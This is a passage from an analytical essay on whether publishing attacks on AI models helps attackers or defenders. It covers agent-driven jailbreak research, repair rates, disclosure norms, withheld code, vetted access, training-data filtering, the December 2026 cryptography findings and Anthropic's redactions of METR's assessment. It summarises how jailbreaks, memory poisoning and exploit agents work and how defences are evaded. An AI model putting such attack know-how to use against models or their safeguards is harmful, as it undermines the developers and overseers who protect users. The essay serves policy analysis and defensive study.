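A(next) = (1 + r − d) × A

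Suppose there are 100 working attacks and r is 0.3, so researchers find 30 new ones in the first round. If d is 0.2, repairs remove 20 and the total rises to 110. If d is 0.4, repairs remove 40 and the total falls to 90.

In this formula, a larger collection of attacks leads to more discoveries, which is what the cycle argument claims. Suppose instead that researchers find 30 new attacks in every round, however many already exist. With d at 0.2, the total rises until repairs also remove 30 a round, which happens at 150. The table follows all three cases, using the same invented numbers:

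| Round | r = 0.3, d = 0.2 | r = 0.3, d = 0.4 | 30 discoveries a round, d = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 110 | 90 | 110 |
| 2 | 121 | 81 | 118 |
| 5 | 161 | 59 | 134 |
| 10 | 259 | 35 | 145 |

For the first two rounds, growth that feeds on itself looks almost the same as growth that later levels off. A few years of rising numbers of attack papers would therefore not show which is happening.

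The best evidence that a larger collection of attacks leads to more discoveries is that Claude got better results with 33 older attacks than with one. Recombination could also make a large collection more productive, because doubling it from 100 attacks to 200 raises the number of possible pairs from 4,950 to 19,900. But most pairs are probably useless, and several results fit better with a steady supply of discoveries than with a growing one. Claude stopped setting records after its 82nd version, different agents arrived at the same idea, and the attacks that AutoRedTeamer's agent added to its library raised the success rate only slightly. It seems most likely that agents quickly use up the good combinations of existing ideas and then depend on people to publish new ones.

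Repair rates vary even more. The 30 attacks in Jailbreak Foundry succeeded 74.5% of the time on GPT-4o, released in May 2024, and 29.5% on GPT-5.1, released in November 2025. That is equivalent to losing about 27% of their effectiveness every six months. The rate of repair may be lower, since many of the attacks were designed for GPT-4 or GPT-4o and might have done worse on a different model even without repairs.

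A developer who understands why an attack works can block more than one attack at a time. Mao and colleagues used their 117 explanations to patch the conditions that made programming agents vulnerable. On one benchmark, attacks had succeeded about 76% of the time before the patches. The patches cut that rate by 41 percentage points, about 14 more than the best general-purpose defence did. Recombined attacks may be especially easy to block this way if they rely on the same few weaknesses.

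For an open-weight model that people have already downloaded, d is close to zero, because the developer can't change the copies. Even a steady supply of 30 discoveries a round would then raise the total from 100 to 400 after ten rounds. The case for a growing stock of attacks is therefore much stronger for these models than for models that companies can update on their own servers.

Nobody has measured r and d together. A research group could do so by running the same agent against each major new model, adding the successful attacks to its library, and recording how many earlier attacks still worked.

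Both rates can change. If better agents raised r by 0.05 each round while d stayed at 0.4, the total would fall from 100 to about 86 and then recover, passing 100 again in the sixth round. But developers can use the same agents to find and repair weaknesses, which would raise d too.

The number of working attacks is also only a rough guide to the danger, because an attacker may need just one.

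## Whether publication helps attackers or defenders more

A published attack reaches both the people who could fix the weakness and those who would exploit it. The offence–defence balance of a piece of knowledge describes whether it helps attackers or defenders more. Scholars of international relations first used the idea to compare weapons, and Shevlane and Dafoe applied it to scientific knowledge in 2020.

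OpenAI announced the language model GPT-2 in February 2019 but at first held back the larger versions because people might use them to mass-produce fake news and reviews. Two master's students at Brown University then built and published their own version to show that holding it back was futile. Another team published the code for Grover, a model designed to write fake news, arguing that defenders needed to study the threat. Both groups borrowed their reasoning from computer security, where researchers routinely publish software flaws. Shevlane and Dafoe responded to this dispute by asking whether that reasoning holds for AI.

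### The factors on each side

"The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge" (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) gives a framework for comparing how much a publication adds to attackers' ability to do harm with how much it adds to defenders' ability to prevent it. The framework leaves out the other benefits of publishing, such as scientific progress, so a paper that helps attackers more than defenders may still be worth publishing.

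A paper does little for attackers who would have gained the knowledge anyway, by discovering it themselves or learning it from each other. Shevlane and Dafoe warn against judging a paper's usefulness to attackers only by the most capable ones. A state that spreads disinformation may employ good researchers, but many other attackers have far less talent and computing power.

A paper helps attackers only if they read and understand it and have the skills and equipment to apply it. Some papers on defences also help attackers, who can, for example, use a detector's design to work out how to evade it.

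The same questions apply to defenders. A warning helps them little if everyone already knows about the danger, but a lot if it reveals one of many hidden weaknesses. Its value also depends on whether it leads more people to look for a remedy and whether a good one exists. A small change may remove some weaknesses, but others may be fundamental to how the system works.

A remedy also has to reach everyone who needs it. The owner of a website can fix a flaw for every user at once, but some remedies require thousands of people to act separately. In 2003, a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key and its lock. The only complete remedy was for each building to stop using master keys. Nuclear engineering is a more extreme case, because the blueprint of a centrifuge for enriching uranium doesn't help anyone defend against nuclear weapons.

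### Why software security may be a bad model

Most of these factors favor publishing software flaws. Programmers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it to users. Finding a flaw is also easier than making a scientific discovery, so attackers may well find one on their own. This makes a reasonable case for publishing a flaw once the vendor has had time to fix it.

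Shevlane and Dafoe warn AI researchers against copying computer security's practice of publishing vulnerabilities, because AI misuse often exploits social behaviour instead of flaws in code. They cite criminals who used synthetic speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone. The attack worked because people recognise each other by voice, which a software patch can't change. A detector for synthetic speech might help, but it could require monitoring calls and would sometimes flag real people.

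They tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will do security more harm than good in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than in computer security. They base this on examples rather than measurements. The examples mostly involve fake text and speech, which no single company can fix. A jailbreak for a commercial chatbot is much more like a software flaw, since the company can change the model for all its users. The warning therefore applies more strongly to research that could help with disinformation or surveillance than to research on attacking hosted models.

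### When both sides have research agents

The framework dates from a time when a person had to read the paper and write the code. Agents have changed one of its factors, the ability to use a paper, more than the others. A large developer already had engineers who could rebuild a published attack, so agents mainly save it time. Agents give unskilled attackers and small companies with no security staff an ability they didn't have, so the effect doesn't only favour attackers.

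Records of software flaws suggest that many new people can now find them. Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026) compared a decade of these records with what AI agents can do in *SoK*. The records credited 10,326 people and organisations with finding flaws in the first ten months of 2026, up from 3,987 a year earlier. Finders with no previous credit received 70% of the credits, compared with 51% in 2025. These finders were all defenders, since they reported what they found, but attackers can use the same tools.

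Agents also make it more likely that attackers and developers would each find a weakness without the paper. This makes both secrecy and publication less useful, because attackers may find the weakness anyway and developers can find it by attacking their own models. As agents improve, a typical attack paper may therefore matter less to both sides.

AI agents change other factors less. They can search for a remedy, but no amount of searching helps if no remedy exists. They also can't install a remedy on someone else's computer.

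Defenders may have better agents, at least for a while. Lbath and colleagues estimate that open-weight models match closed models' scores on security benchmarks about eight months later. During that time, a company that develops a leading model can use it for defence, while attackers who want to avoid a company's monitoring have to use weaker models. The company loses this advantage if it doesn't look for weaknesses or is slow to repair them.

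### Whether the weaknesses would come out anyway

Researchers who publish attacks usually argue, as *Claudini* does, that the weaknesses exist whether or not anyone publishes them, and that silence "only helps the attackers who would find them anyway." Some parts of this argument are stronger than others.

Panfilov and colleagues published an attack on a weakness that already existed, but they also released new programs for exploiting it. A weakness does no harm until somebody can use it, so the effect of releasing the programs depends on how soon attackers would have written something similar.

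Their own experimental results are mixed. Two agents reached the same main idea independently, which suggests that another person with a good agent would find it too. But both agents started from the library of published attacks, and Claude did far worse without most of it. Agents seem likely to rediscover ideas close to published work, and less likely the further an idea is from it.

The argument is therefore strongest for a paper that recombines known methods and weakest for one with a new idea. It also depends on other researchers continuing to publish, because their papers make the next result achievable. This supports Shevlane and Dafoe's advice to choose a rule for the whole field.

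Even if attackers are certain to find a weakness eventually, a delay can be valuable. Lbath and colleagues cite an older estimate that other people rediscover about 5.7% of privately held software flaws each year. They also found that vendors typically take about 110 days to release a fix. The table shows the chance that someone else finds a flaw during those 110 days. The two higher rates are hypothetical and show how agents might speed up rediscovery.

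| Chance of rediscovery in a year | Chance within 110 days | Time until half the flaws are rediscovered |
|---|---|---|
| 5.7% | 2% | 12 years |
| 50% | 19% | 1 year |
| 90% | 50% | 4 months |

If attackers independently find 50% of undisclosed flaws each year, a vendor who learns of a flaw privately will still usually fix it first, but at 90% the odds are even. Faster discovery therefore weakens the case for keeping a flaw secret for years much more than the case for a short delay. If a flaw can't be fixed, publication brings the harm forward by however long attackers would have needed to find it themselves. AI agents may have cut that time from years to months, but a few months can still matter.

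The claim that silence helps *only* attackers is the weakest, because some people would never have found the flaw themselves but could use it once an AI agent had read the paper for them. A researcher who doesn't publish can also still warn the developer first. The argument therefore justifies telling whoever can fix the flaw, but telling everyone requires a further reason, such as a developer who ignores the warning or a flaw that many separate companies have to fix.

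### What defenders have gained

The best evidence that attack research helps defenders comes from repairs based on its explanations of why attacks work. Mao and colleagues found several families of explanations for attacks on programming agents and designed a repair for each. One repair, for attacks that falsely claim authorisation, checks the authorisation before the agent takes a privileged action. Another, for attacks that divide the harm into innocent-looking steps, checks the steps' combined effect.

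The repairs together cut attack success on one benchmark by 41.11 percentage points, but 36.67% of the attacks on one agent and 33.33% of those on the other still succeeded. The repairs worked well against attacks that disguise harm as routine work and less well against those that present it as fiction or imitate a trusted source. Mao and colleagues replayed existing attacks instead of designing new ones to get around the repairs, so a determined attacker would probably do better.

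Because the same explanations also help attackers, whether defenders come out ahead depends on how quickly they install the repairs.

*Beyond Handcrafted Security* (Ruan, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes HARD, a system that updates an AI agent's defences automatically. A language model reads records of successful attacks and can then change the agent's security instructions or the rules that block its actions, but not the underlying model. HARD cut the success rate of direct attacks from 66% to between 12% and 15% (the paper's figures are inconsistent).

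HARD's advantage was smaller when the attacker kept refining its prompts. Those attacks succeeded 26.5% of the time against HARD and 30.1% against the best handwritten defence. These percentages are consistent with a test of 83 cases, which would make the difference only three attacks. HARD did better against attacks spread over many messages, which succeeded 12.1% of the time, half the rate against the best handwritten defence.

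Automatic repair can also make defences too restrictive. In one test, attackers had planted false information in the agent's memory. The agent still completed 58% of its users' tasks with no added defence, but only 7% when GPT-5.5 rewrote the defences.

*Self-Evolving Defense* (Le, Gondi and colleagues, 2026) takes a similar approach. After each task, a judge reviews what the agent did. If the agent caused harm, the system writes a general rule for preventing it and adds that rule to the agent's instructions when a related request arrives. The table shows how often an adaptive attack called X-Teaming succeeded against three models.

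| Model | No defence | Best rival defence | Self-evolving defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 50.0% | 35.2% | 7.8% |
| GLM-5.2 | 15.6% | 10.1% | 8.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 28.1% | 13.9% | 10.5% |

The defence helped the most vulnerable model a lot, but on the other two it was only slightly better than the best competing defence. It also learned from the same benchmark it was tested on, whereas a real agent would face more varied attacks. Le and colleagues cite work showing that attackers can poison the memory of agents that learn from experience, so a system like this could become a target.

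Developers can also load this system in advance with rules based on known attacks, so a published attack could strengthen an agent's defenses before anyone tries the attack on it. Publication would then help defenders directly, and agents would extend that benefit to companies that have nobody to read the papers.

None of this protects an open-weight model that an attacker has downloaded. HARD and the self-evolving defence work outside the model, so anyone who runs their own copy can leave them out. Corsi, Kilian and Mallah (2024), in *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence*, contrast the releases of GPT-4 and BLOOM. OpenAI gave developers access to GPT-4 gradually, which let the company monitor its use and make changes. BLOOM's developers released its code and parameters openly and kept little control over distribution.

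A company that runs an open-weight model in its own product can still put defences around it, so publishing an attack may help protect the company's customers without preventing an attacker from misusing their own copy of the model.

### What happens with software flaws

Nobody has measured how long it takes attackers to start using a published jailbreak. Software security offers a comparison based on data, because it has public records of when people disclosed, fixed and exploited flaws.

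*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents could turn a known flaw into an attack. It used 898 real flaws from ordinary programs, the Linux kernel and V8, which runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Each agent received the source code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggered it. To succeed, the agent had to use the flaw to run unauthorized code and retrieve a secret within two hours.

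Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had restricted to selected partners, succeeded in 157 cases (17%). GPT-5.5 succeeded in 120, and GLM-5.1, an open-weight model, succeeded in 4. When given six hours per flaw, Mythos Preview succeeded in 204.

The models achieved these results in favourable conditions, because Wang and colleagues had turned off the companies' safeguards and the software's standard defences. When they repeated the successful cases with the software defences on, Mythos Preview still succeeded in 45 and GPT-5.5 in 21. When they turned OpenAI's normal safeguards back on, GPT-5.5 made no progress towards an exploit in any case.

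The experiment also suggests that hiding one flaw may not protect a program. GPT-5.5 retrieved the secret 210 times, but 90 of those times it used a different flaw than the one it was given. Some of these flaws were close to the one described, so the description may have led the agent to them. The agent may already have known about others in old software. Because every agent in the main test received the description, the test can't show how much the description helped.

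Safeguards on commercial models protect less once an open-weight model has similar capabilities. Lbath and colleagues report that GLM 5.3 came out four months after Anthropic's partners got Mythos Preview. In a comparison by Anthropic, GLM 5.3 built complete exploits in 12% of 410 attempts, compared with 14% for Mythos Preview.

### How quickly attacks follow disclosure

If agents make published flaws easier to exploit, attacks should follow disclosure more quickly. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre judges that AI will almost certainly shorten the time between disclosure and exploitation, according to *Agentic AI and the Industrialization of Cyber Offense* (2026).

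Public records don't yet clearly show whether publication helps attackers or defenders more. Lbath and colleagues used a US government catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to have exploited. Among flaws added within 90 days of disclosure, the median time from disclosure to being added was between 2 and 5 days in every year from 2022 to 2026, with no trend. It stayed in that range even though the number of disclosed flaws more than doubled, from 39,638 in the first ten months of 2025 to 89,749 in the same months of 2026.

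In another dataset, *Certifying Ghosts* (2026) reports that the median time from disclosure to the first exploit fell from 771 days for flaws disclosed in 2018 to zero for those disclosed in 2025 and 2026. Most of the fall happened before 2024, too early for agents to have caused it. The method may also account for part of it, because a flaw from 2018 has had eight years to attract a late attack, while a flaw from 2025 can appear in the data so far only if the attack came quickly.

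The recorded dates of first attacks are unreliable. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy (2026), in *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?*, examined 3,758 flaws with evidence of exploitation. For 64% of them, the earliest date they could find was the day a catalogue listed the flaw, which was after the attacks had begun. If a catalogue takes several days to confirm an attack, its dates could hide a drop in the time before attacks begin from three days to a few hours. The steady median found by Lbath and colleagues therefore rules out a large slowdown in attacks, but not a modest acceleration.

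There is better evidence that disclosing more flaws need not cause more attacks. In April 2026, Anthropic gave a group of large US firms early access to Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing, so they could look for flaws in their own and open-source software. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) compares these firms with Chinese technology firms, which could not use the model. The firms with access more than doubled their disclosures, and the share of their flaws that attackers exploited within a month fell from 1.4% by about two thirds.

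Mosk found no change in the number of exploited flaws, so that fall in the share exploited does not mean there were fewer attacks. If attackers exploit 14 flaws, the share is 1.4% when firms disclose 1,000 flaws and 0.56% when they disclose 2,500. The result shows that attackers did not take advantage of the additional flaws, which is still good news for disclosure. However, the defenders had a model that was unavailable to the public, so the result is evidence for giving defenders a head start and weaker evidence about publishing to both sides at once.

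Finding more flaws also does not guarantee that more get fixed. At a large programme that passes flaws to vendors, the median time to a fix stayed between 96 and 119 days every year from 2016 to 2026, according to Lbath and colleagues. When finders sent reports in bulk to outside maintainers, only 5% to 26% led to a fix, compared with 58% to 94% of carefully selected reports. Agents that send developers thousands of jailbreaks could create a similar backlog.

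### Where the comparison fails

A patch can remove a software flaw completely, but developers have no equally exact way to change what a language model has learned. Even the targeted repairs by Mao and colleagues let through about a third of the attacks. A jailbreak paper may also describe a method that works on models from several companies, so attackers can still use it on other models after one company repairs its own.

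Hosted AI models have an advantage over most software because a company can update its model for everyone immediately, whereas a patch for ordinary software can take more than six months to reach 90% of a large organisation's computers. This advantage doesn't extend to downloaded models.

A software flaw usually has a vendor or maintainer who can be warned privately and fix it. When a paper describes more persuasive chatbots or better ways to identify anonymous writers, the people affected have nobody to do this for them and may have to protect themselves. They can be more cautious about what they read and post, but they would have to stay cautious, and an attacker's agent can adapt to their new habits.

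## Withholding, redacting and restricting access

Most proposals for limiting misuse fall between publishing everything and publishing nothing. Researchers can delay a release, warn developers first or leave out their code. Companies can also control what their models will do with a paper that is already public.

### The staged release of GPT-2

When OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019, it published a paper but held back the training code, the data and all but the smallest version of the model. It then released larger versions, with 355 million parameters in May, 774 million in August and the full 1.5 billion in November. Between releases, OpenAI and its partners looked for signs of misuse and studied how convincing the model's text was.

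In *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues describe a survey in which Cornell University researchers asked people how credible they found the model's news stories. The full model scored 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the version OpenAI had released in August and 6.07 for the one from May. OpenAI was more willing to release the full model because it scored only slightly higher than the August version. OpenAI had also found no strong evidence of misuse.

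That finding doesn't show that the staged release worked. Misuse would also have been rare if GPT-2 was never very useful to propagandists, and nobody could compare the outcome with that of an immediate release.

The delay was also shorter than OpenAI planned. The two Brown University students published their 1.5-billion-parameter copy in August, more than two months before OpenAI released the original. They adapted Grover's published code and estimated that the copy took about $50,000 worth of computing. OpenAI also said in August that it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Most of these groups withheld their copies, but this made no difference once one team chose to publish.

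OpenAI kept the parameters of its next model, GPT-3, on its own servers and sold access, so it could watch for misuse and close accounts.

### The unilateralist's curse

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg analyse this kind of situation in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). In one example, scientists working on a vaccine accidentally create an airborne form of HIV. Most of them think publishing the discovery would be too dangerous, but one disagrees and mentions it at a conference.

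Everyone in the example means well, but each person has to estimate how much harm publication would do, and some estimates will be too low. If anyone can publish alone, the person with the most optimistic estimate decides for everybody. Auctions have a similar problem, because the winner is often the bidder who most overestimated the item's value.

If each of n groups independently publishes with probability p, the chance that at least one does is

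1 − (1 − p)^n

because the finding stays private only if every group keeps quiet. The table shows how quickly this chance grows.

| Chance that each group publishes | Five groups | Twenty groups |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 41% | 88% |
| 2% | 10% | 33% |
| 0.5% | 2% | 10% |

With twenty groups, each would have to be about twenty times as cautious (a 0.5% chance instead of 10%) to bring the overall chance down to 10%.

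Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg recommend that groups who could each publish the same research talk to each other, vote or defer to somebody who can decide for all of them. Voting is very effective if the groups' mistakes are independent. If five groups each have a 10% chance of wrongly favouring publication, the chance that a majority does is only about 1%. A group that can't consult the others can at least ask why none of them has published.

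Real groups' mistakes are not fully independent, since the groups read the same literature and often share the same assumptions. A lone publication is therefore less likely than the formula implies, but voting is also less useful, because the majority may share the mistake. The argument also applies only when publishing would be wrong. When publishing would be right, it helps that many groups can each do it, and giving each of them a veto would suppress too much research.

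Research agents make the unilateralist's curse worse by increasing the number of people who could each decide to publish a finding. A finding that only five laboratories could have made in 2022 may now be within reach of hundreds of research agent subscribers, most of whom have never met.

### Telling developers first

The most established compromise is for researchers to report a weakness privately to the developer, allow time for a fix and then publish. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for software flaws, normally allows 90 days for a fix and another 30 for users to install it.

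AI researchers have adopted parts of this practice. Zou and colleagues shared preliminary results on GCG with OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic before publishing it in 2023. Later that year, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues found a way to make ChatGPT output passages from its training data, including people's contact details. They reported this to OpenAI on 30 August and published *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* 90 days later.

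They also distinguished between blocking an exploit and fixing the vulnerability behind it. OpenAI could stop ChatGPT from responding to one trick, but the model would still have memorised the text. The distinction matters more now because, if a developer blocks only the original exploit, an agent may quickly find a variant that still works.

Telling developers about a weakness privately before publishing it does little harm to science, since the paper still appears, and it gives them a head start over attackers who rely on publications. It does not stop attackers who find the weakness themselves during the waiting period.

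Many attacks on AI models work against several companies' models, so the researcher has to find and persuade a contact at each company. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposes a shared centre that would pass reports to every affected developer. The centre would not help where no developer can fix the problem, as with models that people have already downloaded or research on persuasion.

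### Conference rules

Conferences could impose common rules, which would partly solve the coordination problem. So far they have mostly asked authors to explain their choices. NeurIPS required a statement on broader impacts in 2020 and replaced it with a checklist the following year. In the 2025 checklist, authors had to say whether they had discussed possible harms and whether they had put safeguards on data or models with a high risk of misuse. They could answer "no" if they justified it, though reviewers could refer a paper to ethics reviewers.

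Other rules push authors to release more. Since 2025, the security conference USENIX Security has required every paper to discuss ethics, but it also expects authors to share their code and data unless they can justify an exception. Sharing is reasonable because reviewers can't easily check an attack without its code, but for a paper on jailbreaks it also helps attackers.

The rules also tend to come too late, because AI researchers usually post their papers online before a conference reviews them. In the July 2026 version of their preprint, Fang and colleagues recommend responsible release practices, but the first page links to their public code. A conference that objected could reject the paper, but people could still download the code.

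A rule would therefore have to affect authors before they post anything. A conference could, for instance, refuse any attack paper whose authors had not notified developers before posting it. The prospect of losing a publication would influence authors who need one for their careers, but it would have no effect on people who don't.

### Leaving out code or prompts

Authors can also publish a method without its code. In the five attacks that Fang and colleagues built both with and without the code, having only the text lowered the average success rate from 86.3% to 66.5%. That loss is real but small for an attacker who can try again. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, an attacker would need about 1.5 attempts per success without the code and 1.2 with it. In practice, some requests probably fail however often the attacker repeats them.

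Without the code, the agents built a version of the SATA-ELP attack from the paper's text that succeeded 54.3% of the time, compared with 48.0% in the original paper. Withholding code helps mainly against elaborate attacks such as GTA, at least until agents get better at filling in the details.

Developers can also run the code against their own models, and other researchers can find mistakes in it. Agents can rebuild most simple attacks from the text, so withholding the code for these attacks mainly slows careful users a little and makes the results harder to check. Withholding code is easier to justify when it does something that an agent can't yet reproduce.

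Leaving out prompts removes more of a typical jailbreak, because the wording is often the method. An agent would then have to write its own prompts from the description, though the Paper2Skill tests suggest that a good summary can be enough for this.

A paper can reveal a lot even without its code. In the AutoRISE paper, Gautam and colleagues printed the full instructions for their agent and the highest-scoring example from each of eight techniques it had developed. They planned to release their code and two sets of 200 prompts when the paper was formally published, but someone with only the paper could already ask another agent to set up a similar search.

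If an author withholds the prompts but publishes the search method that found them, the method can still produce new prompts for a new model. The withheld prompts are the part that goes out of date soonest.

A compromise is to give the sensitive material only to applicants who can show a legitimate purpose. This keeps it available to developers and other researchers, but somebody has to check the applications, and a single recipient can leak the files.

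### Refusals and vetted access

Companies can restrict access by training a model to refuse requests for attack research, or by using a filter to block them. Unlike withholding one paper, this affects every paper the model can read.

OpenAI's normal safeguards stopped GPT-5.5 from developing software exploits in ExploitGym, but commercial models wrote the attacks in Jailbreak Foundry and Claudini. The companies behind these models evidently guard more strictly against their use for breaking into computers than for attacking other models.

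AI companies could extend their stricter safeguards to requests for attacks on AI models, but this would also block many legitimate users. Suppose a company receives 10,000 requests to rebuild a published jailbreak, and 100 of them come from people who intend harm. A filter that blocks 90% of the harmful requests and 5% of the legitimate ones would block 90 harmful requests and 495 legitimate ones. These numbers are invented, but the same problem will arise whenever most of the people asking are harmless.

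Vetting is meant to solve this by checking the person instead of the request. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) describes a recent example. OpenAI announced in September that its Astra model had reached the company's "critical" threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI planned to release the model broadly but to limit its strongest cybersecurity abilities to trusted testers at first.

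Limiting some of a model's capabilities to approved users gives defenders a head start while leaving the rest of the model available to everyone. It also lets a company decide who may study its products. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre and colleagues warned that researchers who test a model's safety can lose their accounts for breaking its terms of use, and that companies may prefer to approve researchers who are unlikely to embarrass them. They asked companies to promise not to suspend or sue researchers who act in good faith, and to let independent institutions such as universities review applications for access.

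Even a fair process would favour people at well-known institutions, because a student or an independent researcher may have no employer to vouch for them. Yet outsiders have found many weaknesses that companies missed.

Attackers who fail the vetting can use an open-weight model instead, and Kimi K2.6's results in Claudini suggest that such a model would often be good enough. Vetting mainly denies them the best models until open-weight developers catch up.

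### Removing papers from training data

Safeguards on an open-weight model are easy to remove, as the spread of models without refusals shows. The developer can try to keep the model from ever learning the dangerous material.

In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues filtered text related to biological weapons out of a training dataset, then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on what remained. They used a list of suspicious terms to flag documents and a classifier to choose which of these to remove. The filtering took less than 1% of the total computing power, and the models did no worse on unrelated tests.

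O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach the filtered models the missing knowledge by training them on 300 million tokens of relevant biology. This worked much less well than it did on models whose developers had tried to suppress the knowledge after training. Filtering is therefore one of the few measures that still protect a model after somebody has downloaded it.

A filter will always miss some documents. In *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), Shilov, Cloud and colleagues describe a method that tolerates mislabelled documents better than filtering does. They steer dangerous knowledge into a chosen part of the model during training, then delete that part. In a test on general biology from Wikipedia, restoring the deleted knowledge took seven times as many training steps as restoring knowledge removed by an earlier unlearning method. But their models were small, and they did not test the method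 on weapons research.

Neither study removed papers about attacks on AI, and removing such papers may help less. The papers are easy to identify, but their ideas also appear in blog posts, news stories and code. Many jailbreaks rely on role-play or persuasion, which a model can learn from novels. A model with no knowledge of jailbreaks might also be worse at recognising them, and would be less useful to people who build defences.

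The most important limit is that an agent can look up a paper. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could still use the dangerous information when it was in their input, for example after a search. In the Claudini experiments, Claude searched online and found a published attack method.

Filtering is also subject to the unilateralist's curse. If nineteen developers of open-weight models remove the papers and the twentieth doesn't, attackers can use the twentieth developer's model.

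### The weaknesses in cryptography

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. In a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026), they describe the weaknesses as mathematical and as having always existed, but don't name the algorithms. The companies have restricted access to the findings, which are more serious than a jailbreak, and will not publish their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries.

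The companies told the US government and consulted it on what to disclose. They don't consider the weaknesses an immediate threat to the public, and they urge everyone to switch to post-quantum cryptography, newer standards that rest on different mathematics. Both have brought forward their own switch from several years away to the first half of 2027.

There is a strong case for withholding a method of attacking an older algorithm that thousands of organisations use. Each organisation has to replace its own systems, which takes far longer than patching one product, and publishing the method would help attackers during all of that time. The organisations can act without knowing the method, because the advice to switch is the same whichever older algorithm is weak.

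The companies did publish an earlier set of results. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and another on a simplified version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither attack affected any system in use. HAWK's designers withdrew the scheme the next day, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude* (2026), so publishing the attack stopped a weak scheme before anybody depended on it. Anthropic appears to withhold results only when they put a working system at risk.

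The December announcement still revealed to rival laboratories that the weaknesses exist, that AI models can help find them and that the newer standards don't have them. Bostrom would call this an idea hazard. The companies presumably kept the timelines secret because they would show how much work a rival needs to do. The companies also acknowledge that there are laboratories outside the United States, and cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. If so, secrecy can only delay adversaries, and its value depends on how many organisations switch to the newer standards in the meantime.

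Vague warnings also cause harm. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026) reports that US agencies issued two notices on 2 December that were hard to reconcile. The National Security Agency, in a notice of its own, described a significant threat to systems that protect sensitive information, while three agencies jointly found no immediate and widespread threat. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026), in *The world is not ending*, describe a week of conflicting warnings that unsettled markets. Bitcoin owners, for example, couldn't tell from the companies' statement whether the mathematics behind bitcoin's signatures was affected.

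The Rupture Brief also objects that two companies and the officials they consult are becoming the only people who know where the internet's cryptography fails. Outside cryptographers can't check how serious the weaknesses are or whether the newer standards are as safe as the companies believe.

Secrecy hinders checking more for some kinds of attack than for others. The cryptography blog post *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) explains that an attack like the one on HAWK is very easy to verify, because anyone can run the code and see whether it recovers keys. A method that only speeds up an attack is harder to check, and even a computer-checked proof needs an expert to confirm that it proves the right statement.

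If the December weaknesses allow a complete break, the companies could prove it without revealing how, for example by forging a signature on a message that an outsider chose. They could not do this if the weaknesses only make attacks somewhat faster. The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026) reports that Britain's cybersecurity agency, which US officials had briefed, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid. The companies are therefore unlikely to have invented or badly misjudged the weaknesses, but everyone else still has to trust a government's assessment.

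The companies are also adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. This conflicts with their own point that people come to trust cryptographic systems after repeated attempts to break them fail. Unless the companies exempt outside cryptographers, fewer people will be able to make those attempts with the best tools.

### Anthropic's redactions

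In the other recent case, Anthropic redacted evidence about AI research itself from METR's November 2026 assessment, including estimates of algorithmic progress, measures from intermediate stages of the research, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

A few weeks earlier, Anthropic had argued more generally in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that some information relevant to safety could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. The company therefore gives outside evaluators deep access and lets them publish their conclusions. Readers learn more than they would from the company alone, and rivals don't get the details.

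The arrangement included some protection against misleading redactions. Anthropic could remove any non-public information without METR's agreement, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had removed something and whether the findings depended on it. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and it took no payment from Anthropic.

But METR's independence has limits. Bot Mutiny reports that METR noted that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between safety and improving its models, before METR had reached a conclusion. METR wrote that the public has to rely on its judgment more than would be ideal.

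*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) shows how the redacted public version of Anthropic's August risk report differed from the full private one. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2." In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but still considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators.

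The public statement was true, but it left out how close and how uncertain the estimate was, which can affect a judgment about risk. METR drew on the private version for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

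Cotra (2026) had made a broader objection in September in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. There are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might escape human control, and companies rarely make claims precise enough for an auditor to verify. She argues that safety standards can't develop if everyone has to rely on opaque judgment. On this view, showing the evidence to an evaluator doesn't fully replace publishing it, because other researchers need to argue about what it means.

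This objection is stronger here than in the cryptography case, where an organisation can switch to a new standard without knowing which older algorithm is weak. Someone deciding whether AI development should slow down needs to know how fast it is going and what might limit it, and Anthropic removed that kind of information.

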